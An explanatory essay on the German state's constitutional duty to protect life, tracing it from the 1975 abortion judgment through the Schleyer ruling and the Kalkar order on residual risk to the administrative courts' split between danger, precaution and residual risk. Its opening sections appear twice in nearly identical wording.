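# The German state's duty to protect life, from Kalkar to Neubauer, and the residual risk of new technologies

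## What is the state's duty to protect life?

The duty to protect (*Schutzpflicht*) is the German state's constitutional obligation to shield life, health and other protected interests from dangers it did not create, such as a violent criminal, a leaking factory or a hazardous new technology. The Federal Constitutional Court derived the duty in 1975, in a case about abortion, from the constitution's guarantee of the right to life, which does not mention it. The court has since applied it to terrorism, nuclear power, aircraft noise, chemical weapons and climate change.

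### The Basic Law and its court

The opening articles of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law (*Grundgesetz*) of 23 May 1949, list fundamental rights that bind parliament, the administration and the courts. In *Problems of Legislative Omission in the Federal Constitutional Court's Case-Law* (2007), Michael Gerhardt, then a judge of that court, describes the binding of parliament as an important innovation compared with the Weimar Constitution of 1919.

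Two provisions matter most here. Article 2(2), in the English version on Legislationline, begins: "Every person shall have the right to life and physical integrity." It permits interference with these rights only on the basis of a law. Article 1(1) declares human dignity inviolable and adds: "To respect and protect it shall be the duty of all state authority." The word "protect" therefore appears in the article on dignity but not in the one on life, and much of the later argument is about how to join the two.

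The Federal Constitutional Court has overseen compliance with the Basic Law since 1951, and nobody can appeal against its decisions. It has sixteen judges in two senates of eight, according to its *Tasks & organisation*. The Bundestag (the federal parliament) and the Bundesrat (the body that represents the states, or *Länder*) each elect half of the judges, by a two-thirds majority, for a single term of up to twelve years. The senates decide questions of principle, and each also forms chambers of three judges. The court explains that a chamber must be unanimous and can grant a complaint only if the complaint is manifestly well founded and a senate has already settled the decisive constitutional point. Chambers deal with roughly 99% of proceedings, according to Tag der Deutschen Einheit's *The Federal Constitutional Court*.

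Most cases arrive as constitutional complaints. Anyone who claims that an act of public authority has violated their fundamental rights may lodge one. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Information sheet*, complainants must first exhaust every other legal remedy and must state in detail how the violation came about, a requirement lawyers call substantiation. They can challenge a statute itself only if it affects them individually, presently and directly. Fewer than two per cent of the 250,000 complaints lodged between 1951 and 2024 succeeded, according to the deutschland.de article *Guardian of the Basic Law* (2026).

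According to the information sheet, a complainant also cannot, in principle, use this procedure to demand a specific action from the legislature. The procedure is therefore much less suited to a complaint that the state has done too little than to one about something it has done.

### Two kinds of claim

Fundamental rights are classically defensive rights (*Abwehrrechte*), which protect a person from interference by the state itself. *Die Grundrechte zwischen Eingriffsabwehrrecht und Schutzpflicht* (Mosbacher 2023), a student seminar paper on the standard doctrine, sets out the test. A court asks first whether the conduct or interest falls within a protected sphere, and then whether the state has curtailed it. If so, the state must justify the measure by showing that it has a statutory basis and is proportionate. If the justification fails, the remedy is simply for the state to stop interfering.

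In a duty-to-protect case, someone other than the state causes the harm, and the complaint is that the state has failed to act. Suppose a private plant gives off toxic solvent vapour. The neighbours could rely on their defensive right if the state ran the plant, but because a company runs it, they must argue that the state owes them action. The authorities could ban the solvent, cap emissions, order a filter, or set up inspections and see whether they are enough. If a court finds the existing protection too weak, that finding alone does not establish which of these measures the constitution requires.

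There are three parties to such a case, and German lawyers often draw them as a triangle of the state, the source of the danger and the endangered person. The endangered person invokes the duty to protect. The company, however, has fundamental rights of its own, and it holds them as defensive rights against the same state. An emission limit restricts its freedom of occupation under Article 12 of the Basic Law, and an order to close the plant cuts into its property under Article 14. Where the source of danger is a laboratory, a ban on an experiment restricts the freedom of research that Article 5(3) guarantees. In practice the state can rarely give protection to one side without taking some liberty from the other. It can therefore go wrong in both directions, by restricting the company disproportionately or by leaving the neighbours below a constitutional minimum. The room between the two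 limits is the legislature's to use, and the Court calls it a margin of appreciation. (The picture fits less well where the danger has no human author. Mosbacher notes that some scholars extend the duty to natural disasters and that others disagree.)

The duty to protect life does not override people's defensive rights against the state. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bundestag authorised the air force to shoot down hijacked aircraft intended for use as weapons. The federal government argued that the provision fulfilled its duty to protect. The Court struck it down in 2006, reasoning in part that a state that kills innocent passengers to save people on the ground treats the passengers as mere objects and so violates their dignity.

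### The abortion judgment of 1975

In June 1974 a reform of the criminal code exempted abortion from punishment during the first twelve weeks after conception if a physician performed it with the woman's consent. Counselling was compulsory. The reform's supporters argued that a woman who feared prosecution would avoid anyone who could help her, so counselling would save more unborn lives than the threat of punishment had. Five *Land* governments and 193 members of the Bundestag asked the Court to review the law.

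The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 25 February 1975* (1975) declared the twelve-week rule void to the extent that it left abortions unpunished without a constitutionally recognised ground, such as a danger to the woman's health. The Court began by explaining that the framers of the Basic Law included an explicit right to life in reaction to the Nazi state's programmes of killing. It read "every person" to include the unborn. It then derived the state's duty to protect life both directly from Article 2(2) and from Article 1(1), which obliges the state to protect human dignity, because wherever human life exists it has dignity.

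The Court left open whether a foetus can hold rights. It relied instead on a doctrine it had developed in the 1950s, under which fundamental rights are claims of individuals against the state and also form an objective order of values that guides all legislation, administration and adjudication. If life is such a value, the state must uphold it against everyone, whether or not the endangered being could sue. The duty is therefore "comprehensive", in that it forbids the state to take life and requires it to guard life against unlawful interference by others. The duty grows with the rank of the interest at stake. Because this reasoning does not depend on pregnancy, the Court could later apply it in cases about reactors and aircraft.

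The Court held that the legislature decides which measures to use to protect life and may prefer social support to punishment. Criminal law is the last resort, but parliament must use it if protection cannot be achieved otherwise, and the Court found that this was the case here. Some women had already decided to have an abortion and would not respond to counselling. The counselling itself was weak, because the physician who gave it could perform the abortion immediately afterwards. The judges also rejected the claim that the reform would save more lives overall, because they refused to set one group of lives against another in this way and found the forecast unreliable. A government representative had expected the total number of abortions to rise by 40%, a figure that another expert disputed at the hearing. The Court added that parliament could not experiment, given the value of what was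 at stake.

Two of the eight judges, Wiltraut Rupp-von Brünneck and Helmut Simon, dissented. They accepted that the state must protect unborn life and disagreed only about who should decide how. Their main objection was that the majority "reverses the function of fundamental rights into its very opposite", because rights that had limited the state's power to punish now obliged it to punish. Under a liberal constitution, they argued, parliament needs a justification to punish people but not to refrain. They also warned that the same reasoning could soon extend to health, liberty or marriage, and that the catalogue of fundamental rights might then become a source of restrictions on freedom.

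The dissenters also objected to the role the Court had taken on. They argued that judges have workable tests for a defensive right, whose content is fairly definite, but that a value can be given effect in many ways, and choosing among them depends on facts, forecasts and compromise, which is the work of an elected parliament. They would have let the Court step in only where parliament had disregarded a constitutional value completely or given effect to it in a manifestly defective way. They also accused the majority of reversing the burden of proof, since parliament could now drop the criminal sanction only if its milder measures were beyond doubt at least as effective. This criticism seems to me a fair description of the judgment, because the majority acknowledged parliament's freedom to make forecasts but then resolved the uncertainty against parliament.

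## What is the state's duty to protect life?

The duty to protect (*Schutzpflicht*) is the German state's constitutional obligation to shield life, health and other protected interests from dangers it did not create, such as a violent criminal, a leaking factory or a hazardous new technology. The Federal Constitutional Court derived this duty in a 1975 abortion case from the constitution's guarantee of the right to life, which does not mention it. The court has since applied the duty to terrorism, nuclear power, aircraft noise, chemical weapons and climate change.

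### The Basic Law and its court

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law (*Grundgesetz*) of 23 May 1949, opens with a list of fundamental rights that bind parliament as well as the administration and the courts. In *Problems of Legislative Omission in the Federal Constitutional Court's Case-Law* (2007), Michael Gerhardt, then a judge of that court, describes the binding of parliament as an important innovation compared with the Weimar Constitution of 1919.

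Two provisions matter most here. Article 2(2), in the English version on Legislationline, begins: "Every person shall have the right to life and physical integrity." It then permits interference with these rights only on the basis of a law. Article 1(1) declares human dignity inviolable and adds: "To respect and protect it shall be the duty of all state authority." The word "protect" therefore appears in the provision on dignity but not in the one on life, which only sets out a right. Much of the later argument is about how to read the two provisions together.

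The Federal Constitutional Court has ensured compliance with the Basic Law since 1951, and nobody can appeal its decisions. It has sixteen judges in two senates of eight, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Tasks & organisation*. The Bundestag (the federal parliament) and the Bundesrat (which represents the states, or *Länder*) each elect half of the judges, by a two-thirds majority, for a single term of up to twelve years. Each senate also forms chambers of three judges. Senates decide questions of principle. Chambers must decide unanimously, and they can grant a complaint only if it is manifestly well founded and a senate has already settled the decisive constitutional point, as the Federal Constitutional Court explains. Chambers handle roughly 99% of proceedings, according to Tag der Deutschen Einheit's *The Federal Constitutional Court*.

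Most cases arrive as constitutional complaints. Anyone who claims that an act of public authority has violated their fundamental rights may lodge one. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Information sheet*, complainants must first exhaust every other legal remedy and must state in detail how the violation came about (substantiation). They can challenge a statute directly only if it affects them individually, presently and directly. Fewer than two per cent of the 250,000 complaints lodged between 1951 and 2024 succeeded, according to *Guardian of the Basic Law* (2026), an article on the information site deutschland.de.

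Under another rule in the information sheet, a complainant cannot, in principle, use this procedure to demand a specific action from the legislature. This rule suits complaints about something the state has done much better than complaints that the state has done too little.

### Two kinds of claim

In their classic function, fundamental rights are defensive rights (*Abwehrrechte*), which a person holds against interference by the state. *Die Grundrechte zwischen Eingriffsabwehrrecht und Schutzpflicht*, a student seminar paper by Mario Mosbacher (2023), sets out the standard test clearly. A court first asks whether the conduct or interest falls within a protected sphere, then whether the state has curtailed it. If so, the state must show that the measure has a statutory basis and is proportionate. If it cannot, the remedy is simply for the state to stop interfering.

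A duty to protect, by contrast, requires the state to act against harm caused by someone else. Suppose a private plant gives off a toxic vapour. If the state ran the plant, the neighbours could rely on their defensive right. Because a company runs it, they must argue that the state owes them action. The authorities could ban the solvent that produces the vapour, cap emissions, order a filter, or set up an inspection regime and see whether that is enough. A court that finds the existing protection too weak has not thereby determined which of these measures the constitution requires.

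There are three parties to such a case, and German lawyers often draw them as a triangle of the state, the source of the danger and the endangered person. The endangered person invokes the duty to protect. The company, however, has fundamental rights of its own, and it holds them as defensive rights against the same state. An emission limit restricts its freedom of occupation under Article 12 of the Basic Law, and an order to close the plant cuts into its property under Article 14. Where the source of danger is a laboratory, a ban on an experiment restricts the freedom of research that Article 5(3) guarantees. In practice the state can rarely protect one side without taking some liberty from the other. It can therefore go wrong in both directions, by restricting the company disproportionately or by leaving the neighbours below a constitutional minimum. The room between the two limits, known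 as the margin of appreciation, belongs to the legislature and the government. (The picture fits less well where the danger has no human author. Mosbacher notes that some scholars extend the duty to natural disasters and that others disagree.)

The duty to protect life does not automatically override people's defensive rights against state interference. The Aviation Security Act of 2005 authorised the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that someone intended to use as a weapon, and the federal government argued that the provision fulfilled the state's duty to protect. The Federal Constitutional Court struck it down in 2006. One of its reasons was that a state which kills innocent passengers to save other people treats the passengers as mere objects, and so violates their dignity.

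### The abortion judgment of 1975

In June 1974 a reform of the criminal code exempted abortion from punishment during the first twelve weeks after conception if a physician performed it with the woman's consent. Counselling was compulsory. Supporters argued that counselling would protect unborn life better than the threat of punishment had, because a woman who feared prosecution would avoid anyone who could help her. Five *Land* governments and 193 members of the Bundestag asked the Court to review the law.

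The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 25 February 1975* (1975) declared the twelve-week rule void insofar as it left abortions unpunished without a constitutionally recognised ground, such as a danger to the woman's health. The Court began by explaining that the framers of the Basic Law included an explicit right to life chiefly in reaction to the Nazi state's killing programmes. It read "every person" to include the unborn. It then derived the state's duty to protect life both directly from Article 2(2) and from the state's obligation to protect dignity under Article 1(1), reasoning that human life has dignity wherever it exists.

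The Court left open whether a foetus can hold rights. It relied instead on a doctrine it had developed in the 1950s, under which fundamental rights are both individual claims against the state and an objective order of values that guides all legislation, administration and adjudication. If life is such a value, the state must uphold it against everyone, whether or not the endangered being could sue. The duty is therefore "comprehensive". The state must not take life and must also protect it from unlawful interference by others, and the duty grows stronger with the rank of the interest at stake. Because this reasoning does not depend on pregnancy, the Court could later apply it to cases about reactors and aircraft.

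The Court held that the legislature decides which measures to use and may put social support before punishment. Criminal law is the last resort, but the legislature must use it if nothing else protects life effectively. The Court found that this was the case here, because some women had already made up their minds and would not respond to counselling. The counselling itself was also weak, since the physician who gave it could perform the abortion immediately afterwards. The judges rejected the claim that the reform would save more lives overall, both because they refused to set one group of lives against another and because they found the forecast unreliable. A government representative had expected the total number of abortions to rise by 40%, a figure that an expert disputed at the hearing. The Court added that the value of what was at stake ruled out experiments.

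Two of the eight judges, Wiltraut Rupp-von Brünneck and Helmut Simon, dissented. They accepted that the state must protect unborn life and disputed only who decides how. Their strongest objection was that the majority "reverses the function of fundamental rights into its very opposite", because rights that had limited the state's power to punish now obliged it to punish. They argued that under a liberal constitution parliament has to justify punishing people, not refraining from it. They also warned that the same reasoning could soon extend to health, liberty or marriage, so that basic rights might become a source of restrictions on freedom.

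The dissenters also worried about the Court's own role. Defensive rights have a fairly definite content, and judges have workable tests for them. But there are many ways to give effect to a value, and choosing among them depends on facts, forecasts and compromise, which is the work of an elected parliament. The dissenters would have let the Court step in only where parliament had disregarded a constitutional value completely or given effect to it in a manifestly defective way. They accused the majority of reversing the burden of proof, since parliament could now drop the criminal sanction only if its milder measures were beyond doubt at least as effective. This seems a fair description of the judgment, because the majority acknowledged parliament's freedom to make forecasts but then resolved the uncertainty against parliament.

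### The Schleyer ruling of 1977

Two years later the same senate considered the duty again in the case of Hanns Martin Schleyer, the president of the German employers' federation. The Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, had abducted him and murdered his escorts on 5 September 1977. The abductors threatened to kill him unless the state released eleven named prisoners and let them leave the country. Schleyer's son applied on his behalf for an injunction compelling the federal government and four *Länder* to comply. The Court heard the case behind closed doors on 15 October and ruled the next day.

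The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 16 October 1977* (1977) affirmed the duty in the same terms as in 1975 and added that the state must take it particularly seriously because human life is of paramount value. It nevertheless rejected the application, and the abductors killed Schleyer within days. The court held that the responsible state organs choose how to protect life, unless only one measure would be effective, which it did not consider to be the case here. It reasoned that kidnappings vary too much for a general rule to fix the response in advance, and that the state owes protection to all citizens as a group as well as to the individual hostage. If the constitution prescribed the response, terrorists could also predict it, which would leave the state unable to protect anyone. For the same reasons, the government did not have to treat all abductions alike.

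Under both rulings, the state may choose how to protect life unless only one means will work, but the judges were readier to find that only one was left in 1975 than in 1977. In 1975 they examined parliament's forecast and rejected it, while in 1977 they did not ask whether anything short of an exchange could still save the hostage. The setting explains some of this difference, since a government handling a kidnapping needs secrecy and flexibility that a parliament revising a criminal code does not. The rulings are still hard to reconcile, because the Court refused to offset lives against lives in the abortion case but let the government consider the whole population's safety alongside one man's in Schleyer. Schleyer is the harder precedent for anyone who wants the state to adopt a particular safeguard, because it shows that the duty can apply in full without creating a claim to the measure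 requested.

### The dispute over the foundation

The Court has not always based the duty on the same grounds. In 1975 it relied on the right to life, the objective order of values and the protection of dignity together. In its second abortion judgment, in 1993, it relied above all on dignity, as Gerhardt points out, and used Article 2(2) to define what the duty covers and how far it goes. The difference matters because the Court has also applied duties to protect to freedom of occupation. Gerhardt lists several such cases, including one about sales representatives whose contracts barred them, without compensation, from competing. An order of values that covers all fundamental rights can explain such a case more easily than human dignity can.

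Josef Isensee, a constitutional lawyer, proposed a more ambitious foundation for the duty in a 1983 book whose title translates as "The Fundamental Right to Security". Christian Starck (2000), in *State Duties of Protection and Fundamental Rights*, reports its central idea that freedom would be worth nothing without security, and that Locke's philosophy of freedom builds on Hobbes's philosophy of security instead of replacing it. On this view, the duty to protect is one of the reasons for having a state at all, rather than an invention of 1975. Starck's own survey gives this view a good deal of support. The French declaration of 1789 names security among the natural rights of man, and the Prussian General Law of 1794 entitled every inhabitant to the state's protection for person and property. In 1847 the liberal writer Karl von Rotteck argued that a state must protect citizens' freedom from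 one another as well as respect it.

The same history also counts against part of Isensee's thesis. According to Starck, nineteenth-century German lawyers generally saw security as a task of the state, and individuals had enforceable rights to it only so far as the legislature had created them. France and England also gave citizens no right to security that they could enforce against the legislature. The tradition thus supports a duty to protect far better than a *right* to protection that a constitutional court enforces against parliament. Starck argues that anyone who derives the duty from objective values should be content to treat it as a function of the state with no corresponding individual right.

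Critics of a right to security fear that it threatens liberty and gives judges too much power. The first concern builds on the dissent of 1975. Once safety is itself a fundamental right, a government can present almost any restriction as protecting somebody's rights, and the state that citizens once needed protection from becomes their protector. The doctrine partly answers this concern, since a restriction still needs a statute and must be proportionate, and the aviation case shows that these limits can hold. The concern about judges is harder to dispel. The Humanistische Union's *Verfassungswidrige Verfassungsrechtsprechung* ("Unconstitutional Constitutional Adjudication") objected that the majority of 1975 had intruded considerably on parliament's power to legislate. In Schleyer, the Court chose to hold back, but the formula it used would also have allowed it to do otherwise.

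Contrary to Starck's preference, the Court's Second Senate held in 1987 that a state that neglects its duty to protect violates the individual's own right under Article 2(2), and that the person affected can challenge this by constitutional complaint. The case concerned the storage of chemical weapons on German soil. The First Senate adopted the same position a year later in a case about traffic noise.

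## What did the Kalkar ruling say about residual risk?

In the abortion and Schleyer cases the threat to life was plain, and the dispute was about how the state should respond. A serious accident at a nuclear reactor, by contrast, will very probably never happen, but nobody can rule it out. In 1978 the Court had to decide how much of this uncertainty people must accept. It held that once the state of science and technology practically excludes serious harm, everyone must bear the risk that remains, which German lawyers call the residual risk (*Restrisiko*).

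### The farmer and the fast breeder

The SNR-300 at Kalkar, on the lower Rhine, was a prototype power station with a "fast breeder", a reactor that makes new fuel as it runs. Its core was designed to burn a mixture of uranium and plutonium oxides, and the uranium-238 around the core would turn into more plutonium. Liquid sodium would carry the heat away to raise steam for a 300-megawatt turbine. Supporters valued the design because it would make Germany almost independent of scarce natural uranium. Its drawback was the plutonium, which is highly toxic, can be used in bombs and, in the isotope that breeders produce, has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

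On 18 December 1972 two ministries of North Rhine-Westphalia issued a first partial permit approving the site and basic design. A farmer who lived a kilometre away sued in February 1973. The administrative court in Düsseldorf dismissed his suit that October, and he appealed to the higher administrative court in Münster.

On 18 August 1977 the Münster judges stayed the appeal and asked the Federal Constitutional Court to review section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act, which governs permits. It requires, among other things, the precautions against damage that the state of science and technology demands, and it does not mention breeders. According to an abstract of the referral, *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), the judges objected that section 7, in so far as it allowed breeders, conflicted with the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law.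 They feared that breeders would commit the country to reprocessing and transporting plutonium, and perhaps to guarding it for countless generations, and they thought only parliament could make such a commitment.

The farmer went further, arguing that a severe accident at Kalkar could cause 40,000 or more cases of lung cancer from inhaled plutonium alone, and that protecting plutonium from theft would mean spying on workers, their relatives and their friends. He also argued that other power stations could supply the electricity at less risk, and that parliament had a duty to set the limit of permissible risk itself. The federal government replied that conventional reactors already produced comparable amounts of plutonium. It added that parliament had known what it was approving and had spent nearly three billion marks on breeder technology.

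The Second Senate of the Court (in German, the *Bundesverfassungsgericht*) upheld section 7 unanimously on 8 August 1978. Its order fills almost sixty pages of the official reports (BVerfGE 49, 89). Taiwan's Judicial Yuan has published a complete Chinese translation, *【快滋生反應器核電廠案】判決* (1978). The American scholar Donald Kommers's English excerpt, *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), leaves out the passage on practical reason for which the order is now best known.

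### What parliament must decide itself

The Court began by rejecting the idea that every important political decision belongs to parliament. The Basic Law gives some far-reaching decisions to others, such as the chancellor's power to set general policy, and a question does not move to parliament merely because people quarrel over it. (Kommers's excerpt has this point the wrong way round. It presents the Court as deriving a general priority of parliament from the principle of democracy, which is exactly what the Court refused to do.)

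Where fundamental rights are at stake, however, parliament must take the essential decisions itself, by statute, and cannot leave them to a ministry. Lawyers call this the essentialness theory (*Wesentlichkeitstheorie*). The Court held that the decision whether to allow nuclear power at all is one of these, because it deeply affects citizens' freedom, equality and general living conditions and brings intensive regulation with it.

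Parliament had taken that decision in 1959, and the Court found that it covered breeder reactors. The Act lists plutonium-239 as a nuclear fuel, and the official explanation of section 7 mentions reactors that produce it. The Act did not have to list the dangers parliament was willing to accept. The Court compared it to the Road Traffic Act, which is not unconstitutional merely because it does not state that parliament tolerates the risks of traffic.

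This comparison shows that the requirement is modest. A hazardous technology must rest on a statute for which elected politicians must answer, but they need not have thought about the particular hazard. A law from 1959 was enough for a plutonium reactor that the authorities first approved thirteen years later.

### Open terms and "dynamic" protection

The Münster court had also found section 7 too vague. In reply, the Court compared three ways in which a statute can tie safety to technical knowledge. If the statute refers to the "generally accepted rules of technology", an authority need only find out what most practitioners think, but the law will always lag behind new developments. A reference to the "state of technology" raises the standard to the front of technical progress. The Atomic Energy Act goes further by referring to the state of science and technology, so authorities must demand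 whatever precautions the latest scientific findings show to be necessary. If engineers cannot yet build them, the authorities must refuse the permit.

The Court saw this openness as an advantage. If parliament had written fixed safety values into the Act, they would have become outdated as reactor science advanced, and the Court called such rigidity a step backwards at the expense of safety. Under an open standard, the required level of protection rises with knowledge, without parliament having to amend the law each time. The Court called this "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". It added that a reactor's risk depends on many interacting factors, from the strength of materials to human behaviour, and that the executive can keep up with them better than parliament.

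The drawback is that the Act leaves the authorities to judge which risks are tolerable. The Bundesverfassungsgericht found only two guiding principles in the Act: the probability of damage must be as low as possible, and the graver the possible damage, the lower that probability must be.

A small calculation shows what the sliding scale could mean. Risk is commonly defined as the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do:

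R = p × D

Suppose a society tolerates a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills ten people. The expected loss is 0.001 deaths a year. For an accident that kills 40,000 people, the probability would have to be only one in 40 million per year to keep the expected loss the same. These figures are illustrative. The Court gave no numbers and did not say whether the tolerable probability should fall in proportion to the harm or faster.

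### Residual damage, residual risk and practical reason

The Court then considered the right to life, distinguishing residual damage, which is harm the plant will do, from residual risk, which is the mere possibility of harm. It read the Act as accepting no residual damage, so the authorities may not license a reactor if building or running it would injure people in a way that infringes their rights. One reason was that Article 19(1) of the Basic Law requires a statute that restricts a fundamental right to name that right, and section 7 names none. The Act does, however, permit a licence where some future damage remains possible.

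That possibility was enough to trigger the state's duty to protect, even though no accident had yet occurred. Building on the 1975 judgment, the Court held that the state must shape the law to contain the danger of fundamental rights violations, as well as actual violations. What this requires depends on the nature, closeness and scale of the danger, the rank of the interest at stake and the rules already in force. Because a nuclear accident would be so serious, even a remote probability of one triggers the duty.

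The Court argued that the state's duty to protect life cannot demand a rule that excludes every danger with absolute certainty, because human knowledge is too limited to provide one. Lawmakers estimate future harm from how often similar harm has occurred in the past, and where they have little experience, they have to rely on simulations. Either way, their knowledge is empirical, and new experience can always correct it, even when scientists regard it as a natural law. In the Court's phrase, such knowledge only ever represents the "latest state of unrefuted possible error". Demanding absolute certainty would ignore these limits and rule out almost any state approval of technology.

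The Court concluded that estimates based on practical reason must suffice for ordering society. The Atomic Energy Act met this test because it allows a permit only if the state of science and technology makes it practically certain that no such damage will occur. Any uncertainty beyond that threshold comes from the limits of human understanding. It is inescapable, and all citizens must bear it as a "socially adequate" burden, meaning one that is part of ordinary life in society.

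The phrase "practical reason" came from an article the legal scholar Rüdiger Breuer had published the same year. The best early commentary is Ernst Benda's lecture, which opens *Technische Risiken und Recht*, by Benda, Joschek and colleagues (1981). Benda was the Court's president, but he belonged to the other senate and had no part in the order. In his summary, there is no fundamental right to a life free of risk, but there is a claim to have risk minimised.

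### Does the impossibility of certainty justify a level of risk?

If nothing can be proved perfectly safe, and the constitution lets the state approve some technologies, then the permissible risk must be greater than zero. This argument seems sound, and it rules out any demand for absolute safety. But it is equally consistent with a reactor that melts down once in a thousand years and one that melts down once in ten million. Benda conceded that, while the reasoning about the duty to protect shows that some residual risk is unavoidable, it leaves open where the limit lies. He also did not think practical reason could supply a sharp boundary, because applying it involves a value judgement.

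The farmer wanted parliament to say how much risk was permissible; he had not asked for absolute safety. The Court dealt with his demand in its discussion of vagueness and held that parliament need not specify this. The argument about changing knowledge is persuasive for the design of valves and cooling circuits, but less so for the overall chance of disaster that a society will accept, because no experiment can determine that figure. The Court acknowledged that parliament could fix values that are stable enough, such as radiation ceilings. Under the ruling, parliament must decide whether to have nuclear power, while officials and their expert advisers largely decide how safe it has to be.

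The word "inescapable" is also a problem, because only some doubts about a reactor come from the limits of knowledge, such as the possibility of a failure that nobody has imagined. If engineers calculate that a core will melt once in a million years of operation, that figure is itself knowledge, and the state can avoid the risk by refusing to license the plant, without banning technology in general. This was the point of the farmer's argument about safer ways of producing electricity, which the order never directly answers. The best available reply is that choosing between sources of energy is a task for parliament. That may well be right, but it is an argument about the separation of powers rather than the limits of human knowledge.

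In Kalkar, the Atomic Energy Act set the required level of safety. The Court found a demanding standard in the Act and held that a law with this standard did not breach the duty to protect. It did not need to decide whether a weaker standard would have breached that duty. The Court therefore approved "practically excluded" as a level of safety, but treating it as the constitutional minimum requires a further inference. The sliding scale supports that inference for technologies that could do as much harm as a reactor, but offers much weaker support for less dangerous ones.

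It is also debatable how far Kalkar applies beyond nuclear power. The Act allowed authorities to refuse a permit even when an applicant met every condition, and the Court accepted this unusual discretion because nuclear law held a special position. The operator therefore had no right to impose the residual risk on its neighbours, even though they could not demand to be free of it. Benda nevertheless thought that nuclear law differed from other safety law, but not in principle.

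The claim that "all" bear the burden also needs some qualification. A farmer a kilometre from the reactor bears more of it than a household in Hamburg, though both may use the electricity. People who will live near the waste in later centuries get none of the power and have no vote. Benda reports an argument by the constitutional lawyer Hasso Hofmann that the state may not expose them to greater dangers than it may lawfully impose on the living. Benda agrees that the risk to later generations deserves some weight, and suggests that nuclear power might differ from conventional technology in this respect.

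### The duty to look again

If today's knowledge is only the latest error that nobody has yet refuted, a decision based on it should be provisional. The Court accepted this, holding that the constitution may require parliament to reconsider a decision if developments it could not have foreseen cast serious doubt on the decision's basis.

The Court saw no such obligation in 1978. Kalkar was only a prototype, and no decision on using breeders at scale was due before the 1990s. The reactor would hold about 900 kilograms of plutonium. Each year about a third of its fuel would go to reprocessing, containing roughly as much plutonium as two large conventional reactors discharged in a year. Whether a plutonium economy would lead to a police state, as some feared, depended on political developments, and expert evidence could not settle the question. The Court held that in such an uncertain situation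 the decision lies primarily with parliament and the government, and that judges have no legal standards for substituting their own.

The ruling still held politicians responsible. Where there is reasonable doubt about whether a danger will occur, every organ of the state must make every effort to recognise it early and counter it by constitutional means. If signs later appear that the feared dangers have some probability of occurring, parliament may have to legislate again.

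The weakness of this safeguard is that the political organs are also the first to judge whether such signs have appeared. A parliament that wants to avoid the question can put it off for a long time. Even so, the duty gives critics of a technology an argument they would otherwise lack, because the state cannot defend a permit just by citing what scientists believed when parliament passed the law. In January 1981, in a case about noise from Düsseldorf airport, the First Senate considered it possible that citizens could bring a constitutional complaint against a failure to improve protection, although the complainants lost.

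### Mülheim-Kärlich and the licensing procedure

In December 1979, the First Senate decided a case about a conventional nuclear reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich, near Koblenz (BVerfGE 53, 30). It confirmed the Kalkar standard and rejected a neighbour's complaint. It also held that the state, by licensing a privately run reactor, assumes a share of responsibility for the danger. This shared responsibility brings the duty to protect closer to the defensive right.

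The majority then extended the duty to the licensing procedure. According to Benda, who presided over the First Senate, an authority may violate the right to life if it ignores procedural rules that the state has enacted to fulfil its duty to protect. Both the majority and the dissenters accepted that some errors in proceedings with masses of objectors will not affect fundamental rights. But a neighbour who cannot prove that a reactor is too dangerous may still be able to show that officials skipped a step meant to protect her.

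Helmut Simon, one of the two dissenters in the 1975 abortion case, dissented again, this time with Hermann Heußner. They gave procedure greater weight than the majority did and described it as a process of communication that can prevent a confrontation between competing rights. They also thought procedural review suited the courts, because judges struggle to assess neutron physics but can readily check whether officials followed the rules and heard the right people. In 1975 Simon had objected to judges taking over parliament's choices, and procedural review offered a way to protect citizens without doing so.

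Benda had reservations about parts of the dissent. He insisted that a neighbour's right to take part follows from the danger to her life and health, and is not a general right to share in government. He was open to courts reviewing the authorities' risk assessments more narrowly, but only if parliament first laid down how the expert bodies behind the technical rules should be composed and work. Until it did, he found it unsatisfactory for courts to treat those rules as binding.

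Procedure cannot settle the level of risk either. An authority might hear every objection, consult a balanced panel of experts and still license a reactor that is too dangerous. But a good procedure can expose assumptions that a closed group of specialists would have left unexamined. This matters a good deal when the legal standard refers to the state of science and scientists disagree.

### What became of the reactor

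The Court left the future of the breeder to politics, and the Bundestag debated it four months later. The minutes, *125. Sitzung* (1978), list a motion by the Christian Democratic opposition on the Kalkar prototype and another by the governing Social Democrats and Free Democrats on a commission of inquiry.

Construction continued. The operator had told the Court that it expected to finish the plant by the end of 1983. Marth recounts in *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte* that repeated political interventions disrupted the work and that the builders completed the plant only in 1985. By then the party governing North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against nuclear power. The reactor never received its fuel. The federal government gave up the project in 1991, and the site later became an amusement park.

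No court ever found the residual risk at Kalkar too high. Politicians stopped the reactor. The 1978 order allowed this because it settled what risk citizens must bear if the state permits a technology, but did not require the state to permit it. The state can still have obligations to the companies involved if it reverses its decision. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Urteil BVG zum Verfassungsbeschwerdeverfahren* (2016), which reviewed Germany's wider nuclear phase-out, found one amendment an unreasonable burden on property in so far as two companies could not use substantial parts of the electricity quotas they had held since 2002.

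## How do German courts separate precaution from residual risk?

The Kalkar order required everyone to bear the residual risk but did not define where that risk begins. The administrative courts, which hear challenges to individual permits, had to settle that question. They have mostly let the licensing authority decide where precaution ends and have checked only how it reached its decision.

### Danger, precaution and residual risk

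German lawyers usually start from a three-tier model that they associate with Rüdiger Breuer, who supplied the phrase "practical reason". The top tier is danger (*Gefahr*), a term from police law for a situation that is sufficiently likely to cause harm if left to run its course. A police officer can judge this from everyday experience, but Marburger (1981) points out that in technical safety law the forecast must rest on expert judgement.

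Precaution (*Vorsorge*) covers harm that is too unlikely or uncertain to count as a danger but that nobody can rule out. Engineers have to extrapolate its probability because they have no long record of past accidents to count. Residual risk is any risk below that level, and the state need not take measures against it. In a nuclear plant, a crack spreading through a main pipe would be a danger. The simultaneous failure of several independent pumps, which has never happened but which engineers can model, calls for precaution. Lawyers class events such as a meteorite striking the reactor as residual risk.

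The tiers also affect whether cost can limit an operator's duties. In his 1981 lecture, published by Benda and colleagues, Ernst Benda reports that Breuer and Marburger would require operators to avert dangers whatever the cost, but to take precautions only if they are technically feasible and economically reasonable. Benda thought the constitution permitted this, but insisted that cost must not decide whether scientific knowledge makes a precaution necessary.

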